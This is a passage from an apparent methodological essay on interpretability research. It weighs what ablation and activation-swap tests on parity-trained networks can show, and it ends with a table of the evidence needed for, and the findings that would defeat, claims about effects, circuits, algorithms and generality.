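At the circuit level, the tests settle both halves of the claim about size (two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one), but settling the size doesn't show that the chosen units are necessary or unique. The 64 success rates include a relevant comparison, in which every unit outside the set is replaced. If the answer still follows the replacement values, the units outside the set carry the parity too. A set that carries parity past the third bit also isn't a full circuit for computing it, because the whole network still reads each bit and produces the final output.

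It is harder to establish that the networks keep a running parity, because a network might instead count the ones and then check whether the total is odd. Copying a count of one or three into the run gives the same answers as copying "odd", so none of the 512 combinations can distinguish the two algorithms. Much longer strings might distinguish them, because a counter with a limited range should eventually fail. The existing tests support the weaker claim that the units carry enough information to determine the parity.

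Whether a claim of generality holds depends on its wording. "Networks trained on parity carry it in two units" is false because there are 20 counterexamples. "Four units are always enough" holds in all 30 runs, but if each run is a random draw from the same training recipe, the rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The sample includes no other recurrent designs. Different sizes also don't prove different algorithms, because one network may spread over three units what another keeps in two, and size isn't among the five kinds of correspondence between models that Trott proposes.

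### Evidence and defeat

The table lists the evidence each kind of claim needs and the findings that should make a researcher withdraw that claim. If a finding invalidates only a stronger version of the claim, the table gives that version.

| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect: changing this component changes the output by this much | The average change on a stated set of prompts, with its margin of error, the replacement value and the metric. To claim that the component's content matters, also a random disturbance of the same size. | A new sample of the same kind of prompt gives a clearly different average. For the claim about content: the random disturbance does as much. |
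| Circuit: this set of components accounts for the behaviour | With the rest ablated, the set reproduces the model's right and wrong answers on new prompts. Removing the set destroys the behaviour. Random sets of the same size do much worse on both tests. For "smallest", every smaller set fails. | The set fails where the full model succeeds, or the model still does the task without the set. For "smallest": one smaller set passes. For "the only circuit": one different set passes. |
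| Algorithm: the circuit carries out this computation | A simple map from activations to variables, fixed in advance. Swaps for which named rival algorithms predict different outputs. Success on new kinds of input that shouldn't matter if the algorithm is right. | A swap produces the output that a rival predicts. The evidence also collapses if a network with random weights passes the same test. |
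| Generality: other networks produce the behaviour in the same way | A stated population of networks and a stated sense of "the same way". The circuit or algorithm tests, repeated on a sample of separately trained networks from that population. | For "all networks": one that does the task differently. For "most networks": a representative sample in which fewer than half pass. |
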